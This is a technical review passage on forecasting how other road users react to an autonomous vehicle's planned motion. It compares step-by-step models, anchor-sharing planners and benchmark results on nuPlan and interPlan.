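Distelzweig and colleagues write that their substitution amounts to "exact conditioning" on the candidate. It is exact in that every forecast step for the other cars uses the candidate's true earlier steps as input. But it leaves out the weights, so it gives p(y | H, do(x)) rather than p(y | H, x). A planner is better off with p(y | H, do(x)), because it gives the chance that the other car slows if the ego vehicle is made to edge forward and turn, which is 60%. The mislabelling matters when someone compares the method with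 a whole-trajectory model on recordings, because the two estimate different quantities.

The mix-up is common. Mustafa and colleagues, who also use a version of SMART, likewise write the unweighted product as a distribution conditioned on the ego trajectory. Seff and colleagues are more careful, saying that forcing the steps approximates an intervention when there are no confounders.

The true conditional forecast is harder to compute than the interventional one. *AIS-BN* (2011) notes that likelihood weighting can converge very slowly when the observed values are unlikely. Suppose an oncoming driver yields in only 2 of 100 rollouts, and an ordinary ego driver would follow the plan with probability 0.95 if the oncoming driver yields and 0.001 if not. The two yielding rollouts then have a total weight of 1.9 and the other 98 have about 0.1, so the forecast is a 95% chance of yielding based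 on only two yielding samples.

The weights are still useful for checking a plan. Their average over the forced rollouts estimates p(x | H), the plan's probability under the model. SMART already predicts the ego vehicle's next token at every step, so collecting the weights takes almost no extra computation. A very low average would indicate a plan that human drivers rarely follow. Tolstaya and colleagues recommended this check.

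Mustafa and colleagues instead compute the probability of each *other* car's sampled motion, to measure how plausible the rollout is. A planner can use this probability to weight a list of distinct outcomes. If it also weights rollouts drawn at random from the same model this way, it counts the probability twice, because likelier motions are already drawn more often. In the left-turn example, the estimated chance of slowing would rise from 60% to (6 × 0.6) / (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4) = 69%.

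### Intentions chosen before the first step

Before tokens became common, step-by-step models mostly used latent variables to represent drivers' intentions. The Multiple Futures Predictor (MFP) of Tang and Salakhutdinov draws one latent value for each agent before the first step. At each step, a recurrent network for each agent predicts that agent's next position from all agents' previous positions and its own latent value. The network does not receive the other agents' latent values, because a real driver can only infer other drivers' intentions from how they move.

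To answer a what-if question, MFP fixes the ego vehicle's positions and rolls out the rest:

p(y | H, do(x)) = Σ_z Πₙ p(zⁿ | H) · Πₜ Πₙ p(yₜⁿ | hₜ, zⁿ)

Here z ranges over the combinations of the other agents' latent values. The probabilities p(zⁿ | H) do not change when the model receives the plan. This too is an interventional forecast, although the paper writes it as a conditional one.

Tang and Salakhutdinov tested these rollouts on a scripted junction in CARLA, where a car turning right either cuts in, gives way or stops. Fixing the ego vehicle's trajectory reduced minADE for one other vehicle from 1.51 ± 0.37 to 1.40 ± 0.34 and for a second from 0.80 ± 0.06 to 0.71 ± 0.06. The first improvement (7%) is within the uncertainty of the difference, and the second (11%) barely exceeds it.

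They also used MFP to plan a left turn across two oncoming cars, choosing the ego vehicle's accelerations by searching over the model's forecasts. This planner had no crashes in 100 trials, even when the test changed the cars' speeds or accelerations. Two reinforcement-learning methods without a predictive model crashed in 1% to 15% of trials. The comparison favours planning with a model of the other drivers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning because it didn't include an MFP planner whose forecasts ignored the ego vehicle.

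*ScePT* (Chen, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2022) treats every road user as a small motion planner. The network gives each agent a reference path, compares it with the agent's current state, and combines the difference with the states of its neighbours to produce the next acceleration and steering command. The agents' latent variables are linked, so the model can learn that two cars' intentions are correlated. The number of combinations of their values grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ScePT splits a scene into groups of at most four vehicles and ignores interactions between groups.

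To condition on a car's trajectory, ScePT fixes that car's motion and rolls out the others. A fixed trajectory doesn't correspond to any latent value, so the model also deletes every term involving that car from the formula for the latent variables. This is simple, but it can change the forecast of the other cars' intentions before any car has moved. Suppose the ego vehicle and a neighbour can each brake or go, and the model gives a score of 3 to both braking and 1 to each of the other three combinations. Summing over the ego vehicle's options gives a 4/6 = 67% probability that the neighbour brakes. Deleting the shared term gives 50%. Making the ego vehicle follow a plan shouldn't alter what the neighbour already intended, so 67% is the right starting point.

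ScePT's examples show how a change can spread through a group of cars. When the researchers made two cars brake at 4 metres per second squared, the model forecast that a third would brake and a fourth would change lanes. When they trained it without a collision penalty, it forecast that cars in that scene would hit the vehicles ahead. The model therefore learned its reactions to unusual behaviour partly from the penalty and not only from recorded driving, just as Tree Policy Planning learned partly from altered trajectories.

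### Motion as a sequence of tokens

MotionLM predicts motion in half-second steps, so an eight-second forecast takes 16. At each step, it randomly samples one of 169 tokens for each agent. Each token combines one of 13 possible changes in one ground coordinate with one of 13 in the other. The model has no latent variables, so different outcomes, such as yielding or driving through, come from this random sampling, in which each token affects later ones.

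Seff and colleagues compared MotionLM with a version whose agents never attend to each other during the forecast. Agents overlapped in 4.0% of that version's forecasts, compared with 2.9% of the full model's. Forecasts also generally became more accurate as agents attended to each other more often, up to the highest rate tested, twice per second.

The comparison of causal and leaking forecasts also covers final error and miss rate. These metrics and the earlier scores show how much of the benefit of knowing another agent's trajectory remains when the model receives that trajectory one step at a time.

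| Forecast of the other agent | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No trajectory given | 1.224 | 14.1% |
| Trajectory given step by step | 1.203 | 13.8% |
| Whole trajectory leaked from the start | 1.180 | 13.4% |

On minADE and soft mAP, step-by-step conditioning kept between 42% and 47% of the leaking version's improvement. Soft mAP improved by 3.7%, compared with 8.2% with the leak. The smaller improvement is closer to what a planner can use, though shared causes may also account for some of it.

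### Plans that respond during the rollout

Because the planner supplies the ego vehicle's steps one at a time, it can choose each step by a rule based on the rollout so far. Only the source of xₜ changes, and the other agents' factors p(yₜⁿ | hₜ) stay the same. A step-by-step model can therefore evaluate such a policy, which a list of fixed trajectories leaves out.

At the left turn, the best policy was to edge forward, then turn if the other car slowed and hold if it didn't. In ten rollouts of this policy, the six in which the car slows have a cost of 1 each, and the four in which it doesn't have a cost of 6 each. The average is 3, the same as the expected cost calculated from the tree.

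In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) built a small traffic simulator to predict how other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle's plan. Every vehicle runs a copy of the same learned driver model. Every 0.2 seconds, each copy receives the road and the vehicles within 30 metres and outputs an acceleration and a steering angle. The simulator then moves all vehicles at once and repeats. The ego vehicle follows its plan, and the others respond to it in later steps.

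In their experiments, however, the ego vehicle followed fixed plans that the researchers wrote by hand. They argue that the ego vehicle's planner must differ from the driver model, since a good forecast has to include the tailgating and recklessness that a good planner has to avoid. They leave that planner to future work, so they haven't tested the design's ability to adapt a plan in mid-rollout.

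The researchers' main example is an all-way stop, where one car wants to turn right and an oncoming car wants to turn left into the same exit. In the original forecast, the first car goes and the second gives way, as in the recording. When they made the first car brake for five seconds, the forecast stayed nearly the same for two seconds, and then the second car went first. A third car behind it also moved off earlier, while the rest of the traffic hardly changed.

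### Errors that build up

Each step starts from the previous forecast, so small mistakes can lead to situations missing from the training data, where the model makes larger ones. Most step-by-step models learn by teacher forcing, in which the network receives the recorded earlier steps and predicts the next one, so it never has to recover from its own errors during training.

Researchers have tried several ways to keep errors from growing. Wu and colleagues sometimes replace a recorded token with another close to it, so that SMART learns to continue from slightly wrong positions. Tang and Salakhutdinov's classmates-forcing gives each agent the recorded positions of the others but its own predicted position, which improved the negative log-likelihood slightly, from 4.34 to 4.20. Seff and colleagues didn't need to add noise, and suspect that MotionLM's coarse tokens already hide the fine detail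 in which errors would grow.

Konstantinidis and colleagues trained their driver model inside the simulator, using a form of inverse reinforcement learning. A second network learns to tell recorded driving from simulated driving, and the driver model learns by trial and error to produce behaviour that the second network can't distinguish from the recordings. In an early version, the rewards were mostly negative, so the simulated cars learned to drive off the road immediately to end the episode. Adding a constant reward at every step fixed this.

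They compared the method with plain imitation of recorded actions on INTERACTION, a dataset of roundabouts, junctions and merges. The results after ten seconds, over seven training runs, were as follows.

| Training | Position error | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded actions | 14.35 m | 10.61% | 5.88% |
| Trial and error in the simulator | 13.63 m | 0.65% | 0.23% |

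Training in the simulator reduced the position error by only 5%, but it nearly eliminated the crashes that a planner would otherwise have to treat as predictions. Both methods received each vehicle's route, which a real car would have to infer.

Training a model to control every agent has a drawback, though, because a planner will later control one of them. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this change on 4,393 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They ran each traffic model once with every agent under its control and once with the ego vehicle replaying its recorded track. A realism score compared speeds, distances, collisions and other measures with the recording. They counted a scene as confused if the score fell by more than 0.05 with the ego vehicle on replay.

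| Model | Realism score, all agents simulated | Scenes confused by the replayed ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

In one TrafficBots scene, the ego vehicle stops at a yellow light as it did in reality, and the simulated car behind drives into it. When the model controlled both cars, both drove through the light. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's robustness to teacher forcing, because the model always trained alongside cars it didn't control. They also retrained TrafficBots with "control dropout", in which each agent has a 10% chance of following its recorded motion during training. This reduced the share of confused scenes from 16.7% to 7.2% and barely changed the realism score.

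The remedy for accumulating errors can therefore make a model worse at the substitution a planner relies on. Konstantinidis and colleagues don't report such a test for their driver model. SMART's 0.6% is encouraging, but it applies only to replayed human driving, which fits the surrounding traffic. In ReactSim-Bench, where the ego vehicle left its recorded path, SMART lost almost all of its lead over an older model.

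### Network calls and random draws

A whole-trajectory predictor produces several seconds of motion in one pass, but a step-by-step model needs one pass for each step. These passes can't run in parallel because each depends on the last. Distelzweig and colleagues measured 17.2 milliseconds per step for SMART, so the ten steps they use to cover five seconds take about 172 milliseconds per rollout. Different candidates can run in parallel on a graphics card, so adding candidates increases memory and computation more than waiting time.

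SMART reduces computation by storing the features of earlier steps and computing only those of the newest one. Wu and colleagues report that each step takes 5 to 20 milliseconds, and under 10 on average. A planner that builds a tree could also use the stored features to continue from a shared beginning without recomputing it. Seff and colleagues name a search tree over joint rollouts as future work for MotionLM.

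Each rollout is also only one sample of what might happen. If the true chance that an oncoming car slows is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of 15 percentage points with ten rollouts and 5 with 100. Rare outcomes may not appear at all. If a collision has a 1% chance, ten rollouts will miss it about 90% of the time, and 100 rollouts will miss it more than a third of the time. For its benchmark results, MotionLM drew 512 rollouts from each of up to eight copies of the network and grouped them into six outcomes, although 32 per copy were enough to beat the previous best entry on the main measure for pairs of agents.

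A planner on a car can't compute that many rollouts for every candidate plan. INTERACT uses one forecast per candidate, so at the left turn its forecast would show the other car slowing in about six planning cycles out of ten and driving through in the rest. Mustafa and colleagues draw several rollouts per candidate but restrict every step to the most likely tokens. This saves computation but removes unlikely responses, some of which may be dangerous.

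ScePT forecasts from the few most probable combinations of latent values rather than drawing them at random, so the same scene always produces the same result. The aim was to keep forecasts from jumping between planning cycles, which later proved to matter for Tree Policy Planning. Forecasting three outcomes took less than 240 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But ScePT was less accurate than Trajectron++ on nuScenes, with a final error of 2.58 metres after four seconds compared with 2.20.

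### Hidden causes and unusual plans

Forcing the ego vehicle's steps removes its factors from the product, but the other agents' factors still come from recordings, so a shared cause can look like a reaction. In the earlier example of two cars braking for the same traffic light, if both drivers decide in the same step, a forced rollout gives the correct 32% chance that the neighbour brakes, because the ego vehicle's braking isn't yet among the inputs. If the neighbour decides one step later, the ego vehicle's braking is part of hₜ and the forecast rises to 85%.

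Ortega and colleagues give the correct update. Let w be the hidden cause, a the car's own action and o what the car observes afterwards:

seeing: p(w | a, o) ∝ p(w) · p(a | w) · p(o | w, a)

doing: p(w | do(a), o) ∝ p(w) · p(o | w, a)

The ego vehicle learns nothing about w from an action it chose itself, so p(a | w) drops out and only the later observations count as evidence. A network such as SMART can't leave out that factor because it has no separate variable for w. Its forecast of the neighbour mixes in what the ego vehicle's braking implies about the light.

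Latent variables could help by representing hidden causes such as the light. MFP samples them based on the past, before any forced step, so the ego vehicle's actions can't change them. But MFP samples each agent's latent variable separately, and the network that predicts the next positions can still learn to infer the light from the ego vehicle's motion. ScePT links the agents' latent variables, which could represent a cause that two drivers share, but it deletes the link to the ego vehicle when it conditions on a plan. None of these papers tests whether the latent variables capture hidden causes.

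Plans that are rare in the training data would be a problem even if the recordings showed every cause. SMART's added noise covers only small deviations from how people drove. Training in a simulator exposes a driver model to many more situations, but what it learns to do in them depends on the second network's measure of realistic driving, which is also learned from recordings. When the average weight is very low, the planner can reject the plan or leave a larger margin.

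## Using conditioned forecasts in a planner, and what they gain

A planner that compares a thousand candidate trajectories would ideally have a separate forecast for each one. But a step-by-step model such as SMART needs ten sequential network passes for one five-second rollout, so recent planners let many trajectories share a forecast. This works only if the shared forecast stays valid for trajectories that differ from the one it was conditioned on.

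### Five anchors and 1,200 plans

The INTERACT planner of Distelzweig and colleagues makes five forecasts per planning cycle and scores about 1,200 trajectories against them. It works as follows.

1. Build candidate trajectories from the map. Each one joins the ego vehicle's position to its own lane or a neighbouring lane by a smooth curve, merging early or late, and follows one of five speed profiles.
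2. Keep five of them, called anchors. The first is the candidate with the highest score, and each later one is the candidate farthest from those already chosen. This gives five different manoeuvres and not five versions of the best one.
3. Run SMART once for each anchor, forcing the ego vehicle's steps to follow it.
4. Refine each anchor against its own forecast. The planner draws 24 random variations of the acceleration and steering, keeps the best six, centres the next draw on those six, and repeats this ten times.
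5. Drive the refined plan with the highest score.

In the refinement step, the planner maximises

J(u) = S(p, Ŷᵢ) − λ · (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ − aₜ‖

Here u is a sequence of controls, p the path it produces, a the anchor, and Ŷᵢ the forecast for that anchor. The score S covers collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road. The second term penalizes the path's average distance from the anchor, with weight λ = 0.1. The planner never runs SMART again during refinement. Separate forecasts for all 5 × 10 × 24 = 1,200 variations would take 240 times as many rollouts.

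### Do drivers respond to intent or to exact motion?

Distelzweig and colleagues justify sharing a forecast by arguing that other drivers react mainly to the intent a trajectory expresses and hardly to its exact form. They treat two anchors in the same lane with different target speeds as different intents, so an anchor fixes the rough timing that a goal leaves open.

The researchers' own test of the penalty limits the claim. When they removed the penalty by setting λ to zero, the ego vehicle's progress score rose by 4.0 points on the Test14-hard benchmark. But its time-to-collision compliance, the share of scenarios in which it always stays at least a minimum time away from a collision, fell by 6.3 points there and by 6.7 points on a set of lane changes. If drivers responded only to intent, refining a plan within one manoeuvre should not have made the forecast less reliable. The researchers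 explain the drop by saying that a forecast holds only near its anchor, and so concede that exact motion matters beyond some distance from it.

The drop has another possible cause. The refinement searches hundreds of variations for the one that scores best against a single predicted future, so it tends to find plans that pass close to the predicted positions of other cars. An error in those positions can then bring the cars too close together, even if no other driver reacts to the ego vehicle. Running SMART again on the refined plans and measuring how far the other cars' predicted positions shifted would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

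The 6.7-point difference on the lane-change set amounts to two of its 30 scenarios. On Test14-hard, the reported differences are mostly multiples of 0.37 points, which implies about 270 scenarios. The 6.3-point difference there is then about 17 scenarios, so most of the evidence that the penalty matters comes from Test14-hard.

A penalty on average distance from the anchor can also miss small changes that matter. Suppose an anchor takes the ego vehicle through a conflict point after four seconds at a steady 10 metres per second. A refined plan that brakes gently, at 0.625 metres per second squared, is still 5 metres short of the point after four seconds and reaches it about 0.7 seconds late. Its average distance from the anchor over those four seconds is only 1.7 metres. A crossing driver might yield if the ego vehicle followed the anchor but not if it followed the refined plan, yet the planner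 would score both plans against the same forecast.

The planner also turns off the penalty, by setting λ to zero, if an anchor collides with another car in its own forecast, so that the search can move away from the collision. The resulting plan may be far from the anchor, in which case the forecast describes how others would react to a manoeuvre the ego vehicle no longer plans to make.

### Other ways to share forecasts

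HYPE, a planner by Yu and colleagues, uses a network to propose three ego trajectories of three seconds each in every planning cycle. A second network forecasts traffic for each trajectory as an occupancy grid, which gives the probability that another road user will cover each 25-centimetre cell of the surrounding area at each moment. A Monte Carlo tree search then runs 200 iterations around each proposal, slightly varying the acceleration and steering, and reads the collision risk from the grid without calling the network again. The search's cost function also penalises distance from the proposal. Yu and colleagues added this penalty mainly to preserve the learned driving style without many hand-tuned costs, but it also keeps the plan close to the trajectory on which the forecast was conditioned.

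BIBeR (Bayesian Iterative Best Response) gets by with a single forecast, made without any information about the ego vehicle's plan. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, start from five possible trajectories for each nearby car and 128 for the ego vehicle. Each trajectory has a weight, and in each of ten rounds every agent in turn updates its weights in response to the others':

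new weight = old weight · exp(c · R)

R is a reward for progress and comfort, with penalties for colliding with or coming too close to other drivers if they follow their likely trajectories. The factor c, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reweighted forecast has matched that driver's recent motion compared with the original forecast.

At the left turn, suppose the ego vehicle's weight is mostly on turning, so that the oncoming driver's reward is 1 lower for driving through than for yielding. Each round then divides the odds of driving through by 2.7 if c = 1, but by only 1.2 if c = 0.2. If the rewards stayed the same for ten rounds, the odds would fall by a factor of 22,000 with c = 1 and 7.4 with c = 0.2. The forecast for a driver who has ignored the ego vehicle so far therefore stays close to the original one.

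BIBeR derives other drivers' reactions from a hand-written reward function rather than from recorded responses, so it assumes that they want to avoid a collision as much as the reward implies. The factor c limits the error from this assumption only after a driver's motion has revealed it. Trautman raised a similar worry about a robot that expects everyone to give way.

BIBeR's performance also depends on its starting forecast. When Distelzweig and colleagues replaced that forecast with a joint forecast of all agents, BIBeR's score on Val14, a benchmark of mostly ordinary driving, fell from 89.79 to 81.85. They suggest that a joint forecast already fixes who yields to whom, while separate forecasts leave that for the planner to decide.

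Mustafa and colleagues use path-integral control, which samples many control sequences, weights each one so that its weight falls exponentially with its cost, and executes the first step of the weighted average. They group similar sampled trajectories and pick one representative from each group. SMART rolls out several futures for each representative, and all trajectories in the group share them. Like INTERACT, this method assumes that reactions change little between similar plans, but it has no penalty term because each sample stays in its original group.

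The table adds three intermediate versions to the earlier comparison between this planner (last row) and its predict-then-plan counterpart (first row).

| What the forecast takes into account | Merges completed | Collisions on the on-ramp | Deadlocks at left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ego plan | 37.5% | 10% | 15% |
| Only the plan from the previous cycle | 56.25% | 25% | 10% |
| Each group, most likely response only | 62.5% | 20% | 20% |
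| Each group, several responses, fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 30% |
| Each group, several responses, updated probabilities | 75% | 0% | 5% |

All the conditioned versions merged more often than the one without an ego plan. But three of the four collided more often on the on-ramp, because their forecasts overestimated how readily other drivers would yield. The ranking among these versions is uncertain, since collision rates of 10% and 25% over 20 runs mean only two and five collisions. The results still fit the concern that a conditioned forecast can make a planner too aggressive.

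### Latent scenes in end-to-end systems

End-to-end systems can compute a forecast for every candidate because they predict compact learned features of the scene rather than each road user's path. *ProDrive* (Fu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 candidate trajectories and predicts a future bird's-eye-view feature map for each. ActWorld-JEPA does something similar for 32 candidates, each with eight positions over four seconds. Both produce the future in successive steps, but their designs do not respect the order of events as MotionLM does.

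In *ActWorld-JEPA*, a transformer reads all eight positions of a candidate and pools them into one summary vector, which the model uses to modify its representation of the present scene before the first forecast step. The transformer also produces the input for each step, after mixing information from all eight positions. Two candidates that are identical for two seconds and then differ can therefore receive different forecasts for the first half second.

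ProDrive has the same property. A single token encodes the geometry of the whole candidate, and the model reads it at the first step. The model also receives a feature vector from the planner for each step. The planner computes these vectors while exchanging information among the positions of all candidates, so even a position in another candidate can influence the forecast.

These systems compare complete candidate plans, so the leak doesn't disrupt a tree search, but it can still make a plan look safer than it is.

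The training targets limit what ActWorld-JEPA and ProDrive can learn about how other road users react to the ego vehicle. ActWorld-JEPA compares its forecast with the real future only for the trajectory the human drove. Its forecasts for the other candidates are trained only through an objective that rewards ranking the candidate closest to the human's path first. ProDrive builds a candidate's target by taking the recorded future scene and drawing the ego vehicle where that candidate would put it. The other road users keep their recorded positions, so the network is trained to predict that they don't react.

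Fu and colleagues and ActWorld-JEPA both report results on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which the other road users replay their recorded motion. When Fu and colleagues replaced the scene forecast with a small network that scores each trajectory directly, the planning score fell from 86.6 to 83.5. The forecast's benefit did not come from predicting reactions to the plan, since the other road users in the test don't react. ActWorld-JEPA lists tests with reactive traffic as future work.

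The table compares the planners by what they condition on.

| Planner | What the forecaster receives about the ego vehicle | Forecasts per cycle | Can later ego motion change earlier forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACT | 5 anchors, one step at a time | 5 | no, except within a half-second step |
| HYPE | 3 whole proposals | 3 | yes |
| BIBeR | nothing; reweighting comes afterwards | 1 | yes, through the weights |
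| Path-integral control | one trajectory per group, one step at a time | several per group | no, except within a step |
| ProDrive | 64 whole candidates | 64 | yes |
| ActWorld-JEPA | 32 whole candidates | 32 | yes |

HYPE leaks the ego vehicle's later planned motion into its earliest prediction, because its network receives the whole three-second proposal when it predicts the first grid. In BIBeR, a conflict at second four lowers the weight of the other car's entire trajectory, including its first second. BIBeR's game assumes that drivers foresee the conflict, which is sometimes true.

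### Run time

Besides the 172 milliseconds that SMART needs for its ten steps, Distelzweig and colleagues list 32.6 milliseconds for generating an anchor and 31.8 for refining it. The last two SMART steps cover a fifth second, which the planner needs to check the time to collision at the end of a four-second plan. The total is

32.6 + 10 × 17.2 + 31.8 = 236.4 ms per anchor

The five anchors can run in parallel, so on hardware that handles five at once, a planning cycle could take about as long as a single anchor. Run one after another, they would take about 1.2 seconds. With eight steps, the time per anchor falls to 202 milliseconds, and performance drops slightly. The paper's simulator, nuPlan, requires a new plan every 100 milliseconds, so INTERACT would need to run more than twice as fast to keep up in real time.

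HYPE takes 661 milliseconds with three proposals and 630 without conditioning the forecast on them, so conditioning adds only 31 milliseconds. Most of the time goes to the tree search and drawing the input images. BIBeR takes 257 milliseconds, including 85 for its ten rounds of reweighting. ActWorld-JEPA takes about 47 milliseconds for the whole network, including camera processing but not image preparation. The papers use different hardware and count different steps, so these figures allow only a rough comparison.

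### What the closed-loop scores show

Most of the closed-loop evidence comes from nuPlan and interPlan, a set of harder scenes made by editing nuPlan scenes. Both use a score from 0 to 100 that combines collisions, progress, comfort and other measures. nuPlan's Val14 set contains 1,118 scenarios from 14 types of mostly routine driving. The common version of interPlan has 80 scenarios, including parked cars in the way, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic, and the full version has 335. The lane-change set has 30.

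The main baseline is PDM-Closed, which won the nuPlan competition. It considers 15 trajectories along its own lane, combining five target speeds with three sideways offsets, and assumes that every other car keeps its current velocity. SPDM adds trajectories into neighbouring lanes and keeps the constant-velocity forecasts. In the simulations reported in the table, the other cars react to the ego vehicle according to the intelligent driver model (IDM), the formula that Tang and colleagues used for their simulated crossing.

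| Planner | Forecast of other cars | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan, 80 | Lane changes, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | constant velocity | 92.12 | 75.19 | 41.88 | 61.55 |
| SPDM | constant velocity | 92.72 | 80.75 | 63.66 | 84.07 |
| BIBeR | learned, then reweighted | 89.79 | 79.57 | 55.59 | 81.17 |
| BIBeR-CV | the same, after a constant-velocity filter | 92.75 | 83.00 | 60.05 | 84.53 |
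| INTERACT | learned, conditioned on anchors | 93.18 | 85.28 | 58.29 | 89.07 |
| TerraZero | none | 94.19 | not reported | 70.87 | not reported |

Constant-velocity forecasts are nearly enough on Val14. INTERACT scores only 1.06 points higher than PDM-Closed, which uses them, and unfiltered BIBeR scores lower than PDM-Closed. In ordinary driving, the ego vehicle's plan rarely changes what others do, so a learned forecast can add errors without adding useful information.

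The gaps are larger on Test14-hard, but the way it was built favours newer planners. Researchers ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each type and kept the 20 of each type on which it scored lowest. Any planner that fails on different scenarios will look better than PDM-Closed on this benchmark.

INTERACT's strongest result is on the lane changes, where it scores 4.5 points higher than BIBeR-CV. Distelzweig and colleagues also swapped only the forecasts in their planner to test how much of its performance comes from conditioning. The table gives the change in score.

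| Forecast used in INTERACT | Test14-hard | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, without the anchor | +0.14 | −4.36 |
| Constant velocity | −1.24 | −3.79 |

Conditioning makes no measurable difference on Test14-hard. It changes the score by only 0.14, and two evaluations of the same complete planner differed by half that much. The planner scored 85.28 in the paper's main comparison and 85.35 in the test of conditioning. On the lane changes, conditioning puts INTERACT ahead. Without it, INTERACT would score 84.71, about the same as SPDM.

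The loss of 4.36 points came mainly from progress, which fell by 6.12 points. Collisions and time-to-collision compliance didn't change, so conditioning improved progress there without a measured gain in safety. As with Tree Policy Planning, the evidence for better progress is stronger than the evidence for fewer crashes. The sample is also only 30 scenarios. An average difference of 4.36 points totals about 131 points across them, a little more than the full score of one scenario, so a few scenes could produce the whole difference.

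In HYPE, by contrast, adding the ego proposal to the forecast cut the collision rate from 1.5% to 0.5% in 200 dynamic scenarios with reactive traffic and raised the score from 0.904 to 0.913. When the other cars replayed their recorded motion, the collision rate stayed at 2%, as expected if conditioning helps by predicting reactions. However, the reduction with reactive traffic was only from three collisions to one. On the same scenarios, PDM-Closed scored slightly higher than HYPE, at 0.915, with three collisions.

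Comparisons between papers are less reliable than these internal tests. DTPP scores 85.91 on Val14 with reactive traffic in the paper by Yu and colleagues, 68.23 in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* and 66.09 in the INTERACT paper. The highest and lowest scores differ by nearly 20 points, probably because the teams trained or configured DTPP differently. Most differences between the leading planners are much smaller.

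### Why a crude filter helps BIBeR

BIBeR-CV differs from BIBeR only in that, before the reweighting starts, it removes ego trajectories that look bad if every other car keeps its current velocity. This raised the score by 2.1 to 4.5 points on every benchmark with reactive traffic.

Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the simulated drivers. IDM cars don't drive like the people in the training data, so a network that learned from people predicts them badly. Since nuPlan replans every 0.1 seconds, they compared the forecasts at that horizon. Assuming constant velocity was more accurate than using BIBeR's learned forecaster, though by a smaller margin when a learned model drove the other cars. A car's velocity barely changes in 0.1 seconds, so constant velocity is hard to beat in any traffic. We can learn little from this comparison about forecasts several seconds ahead, which the decision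 to merge depends on.

The filter's benefit could therefore disappear with more realistic traffic. A test of the whole approach compared unfiltered BIBeR with SPDM, which doesn't model interaction, while SMART controlled the other cars.

| SMART traffic | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 88.53 | 87.36 |
| Test14-random | 89.50 | 86.50 |
| Test14-hard | 75.01 | 75.72 |
| Lane changes | 63.40 | 70.03 |

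BIBeR gained 6.6 points on lane changes and lost 3 on Test14-random, a random sample of routine driving. Its forecasts came from a different network than the one controlling the traffic, so the comparison avoids one kind of circularity. INTERACT would not avoid it in SMART traffic, because its forecaster would be a version of the simulator.

### Better forecasts or better plans

*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* tests whether planners would drive better with perfect forecasts by replacing the forecasts in several planners with what the other cars would really do. In reactive traffic, the replacement was the IDM response to the ego vehicle's plan, so DTPP received the correct reaction to each of its branches. The table shows scores in reactive traffic.

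| Planner and benchmark | Own forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP, Val14 | 68.23 | 64.04 | 54.81 |
| DTPP, interPlan | 37.27 | 25.12 | 21.72 |
| DIPP, Val14 | 77.65 | 79.02 | 56.86 |
| DIPP, interPlan | 21.25 | 12.90 | 13.07 |

The planner DIPP predicts other road users' motion and an initial plan together, then improves the plan by optimisation. Having some forecast clearly matters, since removing it lowered DTPP's score on Val14 by 13 points and DIPP's by 21. A perfect forecast added at most about a point, and on interPlan it made both planners worse.

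Perfect forecasts reduced DTPP's collisions on interPlan but lowered its total score. One likely reason for the lower score is that DTPP's cost function learned to work with the network's own forecasts, including their errors. The experiment shows that these planners make poor use of correct forecasts, but a planner built to use them could still benefit.

PDM-Closed can use perfect forecasts in place of constant-velocity ones only when the other cars replay a recording, because a planner that forecasts before it plans can't account for how they will react. Perfect forecasts raised the score from 92.84 to 93.80, and removing forecasts lowered it to 41.07. In routine traffic, constant-velocity forecasts therefore already give this planner nearly all the benefit that forecasts can bring.

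Varying the plans had a much larger effect. SPDM's score on interPlan rose from 42.00 with 15 candidate trajectories to 63.66 with 60, while PDM-Closed with 60 reached only 42.96, because its extra candidates all stayed in the same lane. A planner with no lane change among its candidates can't benefit from knowing that another driver would let it in. Similarly, in INTERACT's own tests, removing the anchors lowered its score by 12 to 13 points, about three times as much as removing the conditioning on lane changes.

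SPDM also scores higher than INTERACT on the 80 interPlan scenarios, 63.66 against 58.29, although it assumes that other road users don't react to the ego vehicle. The INTERACT paper does not compare against SPDM. Distelzweig is the first author of the papers on SPDM, BIBeR and INTERACT, so the three planners share much of their design, and we can learn more about forecasting by comparing them with each other than with an unrelated planner.

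*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives some evidence that better forecasts help planning. The study uses linear readouts to find out what driving networks internally predict about nearby cars. Replacing wrong internal predictions with correct ones moved the networks' plans back on course and reduced collisions, although the study measured those collisions in the networks' internal representations and not by driving the corrected plans. The same networks also drove worse when the researchers removed the surrounding vehicles, which should have made driving easier, so they partly relied on other cars for the wrong reasons.

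### Driving without an explicit forecast

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) has the highest scores on Val14 and on the 80 interPlan scenarios, but it makes no forecast that could be conditioned on a plan. It trains a single network by self-play, with copies of the network driving many of the cars in a simulator and learning by trial and error. The training scenes use real maps but no recorded driving, and they include rule-based vehicles, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. The network can learn that edging forward makes others brake, because this happens in training, but the knowledge stays implicit in its choice of actions.

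On the full interPlan set, the order reverses, with INTERACT scoring 79.11 and TerraZero 71.31. If the 80 common scenarios are part of the 335, INTERACT averages about 85.6 on the other 255 and TerraZero about 71.4. TerraZero would then perform about equally well on both parts, while INTERACT would be much weaker on the 80. Which approach looks better on interPlan therefore depends on which scenarios the researchers report.

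Self-play doesn't solve the problem of learning human reactions either. TerraZero trains with copies of itself and rule-based cars, so it learns when those cars, rather than human drivers, will let it in. Some of that training may carry over well to the nuPlan benchmark because its traffic is also rule-based.

### What simulated drivers can prove

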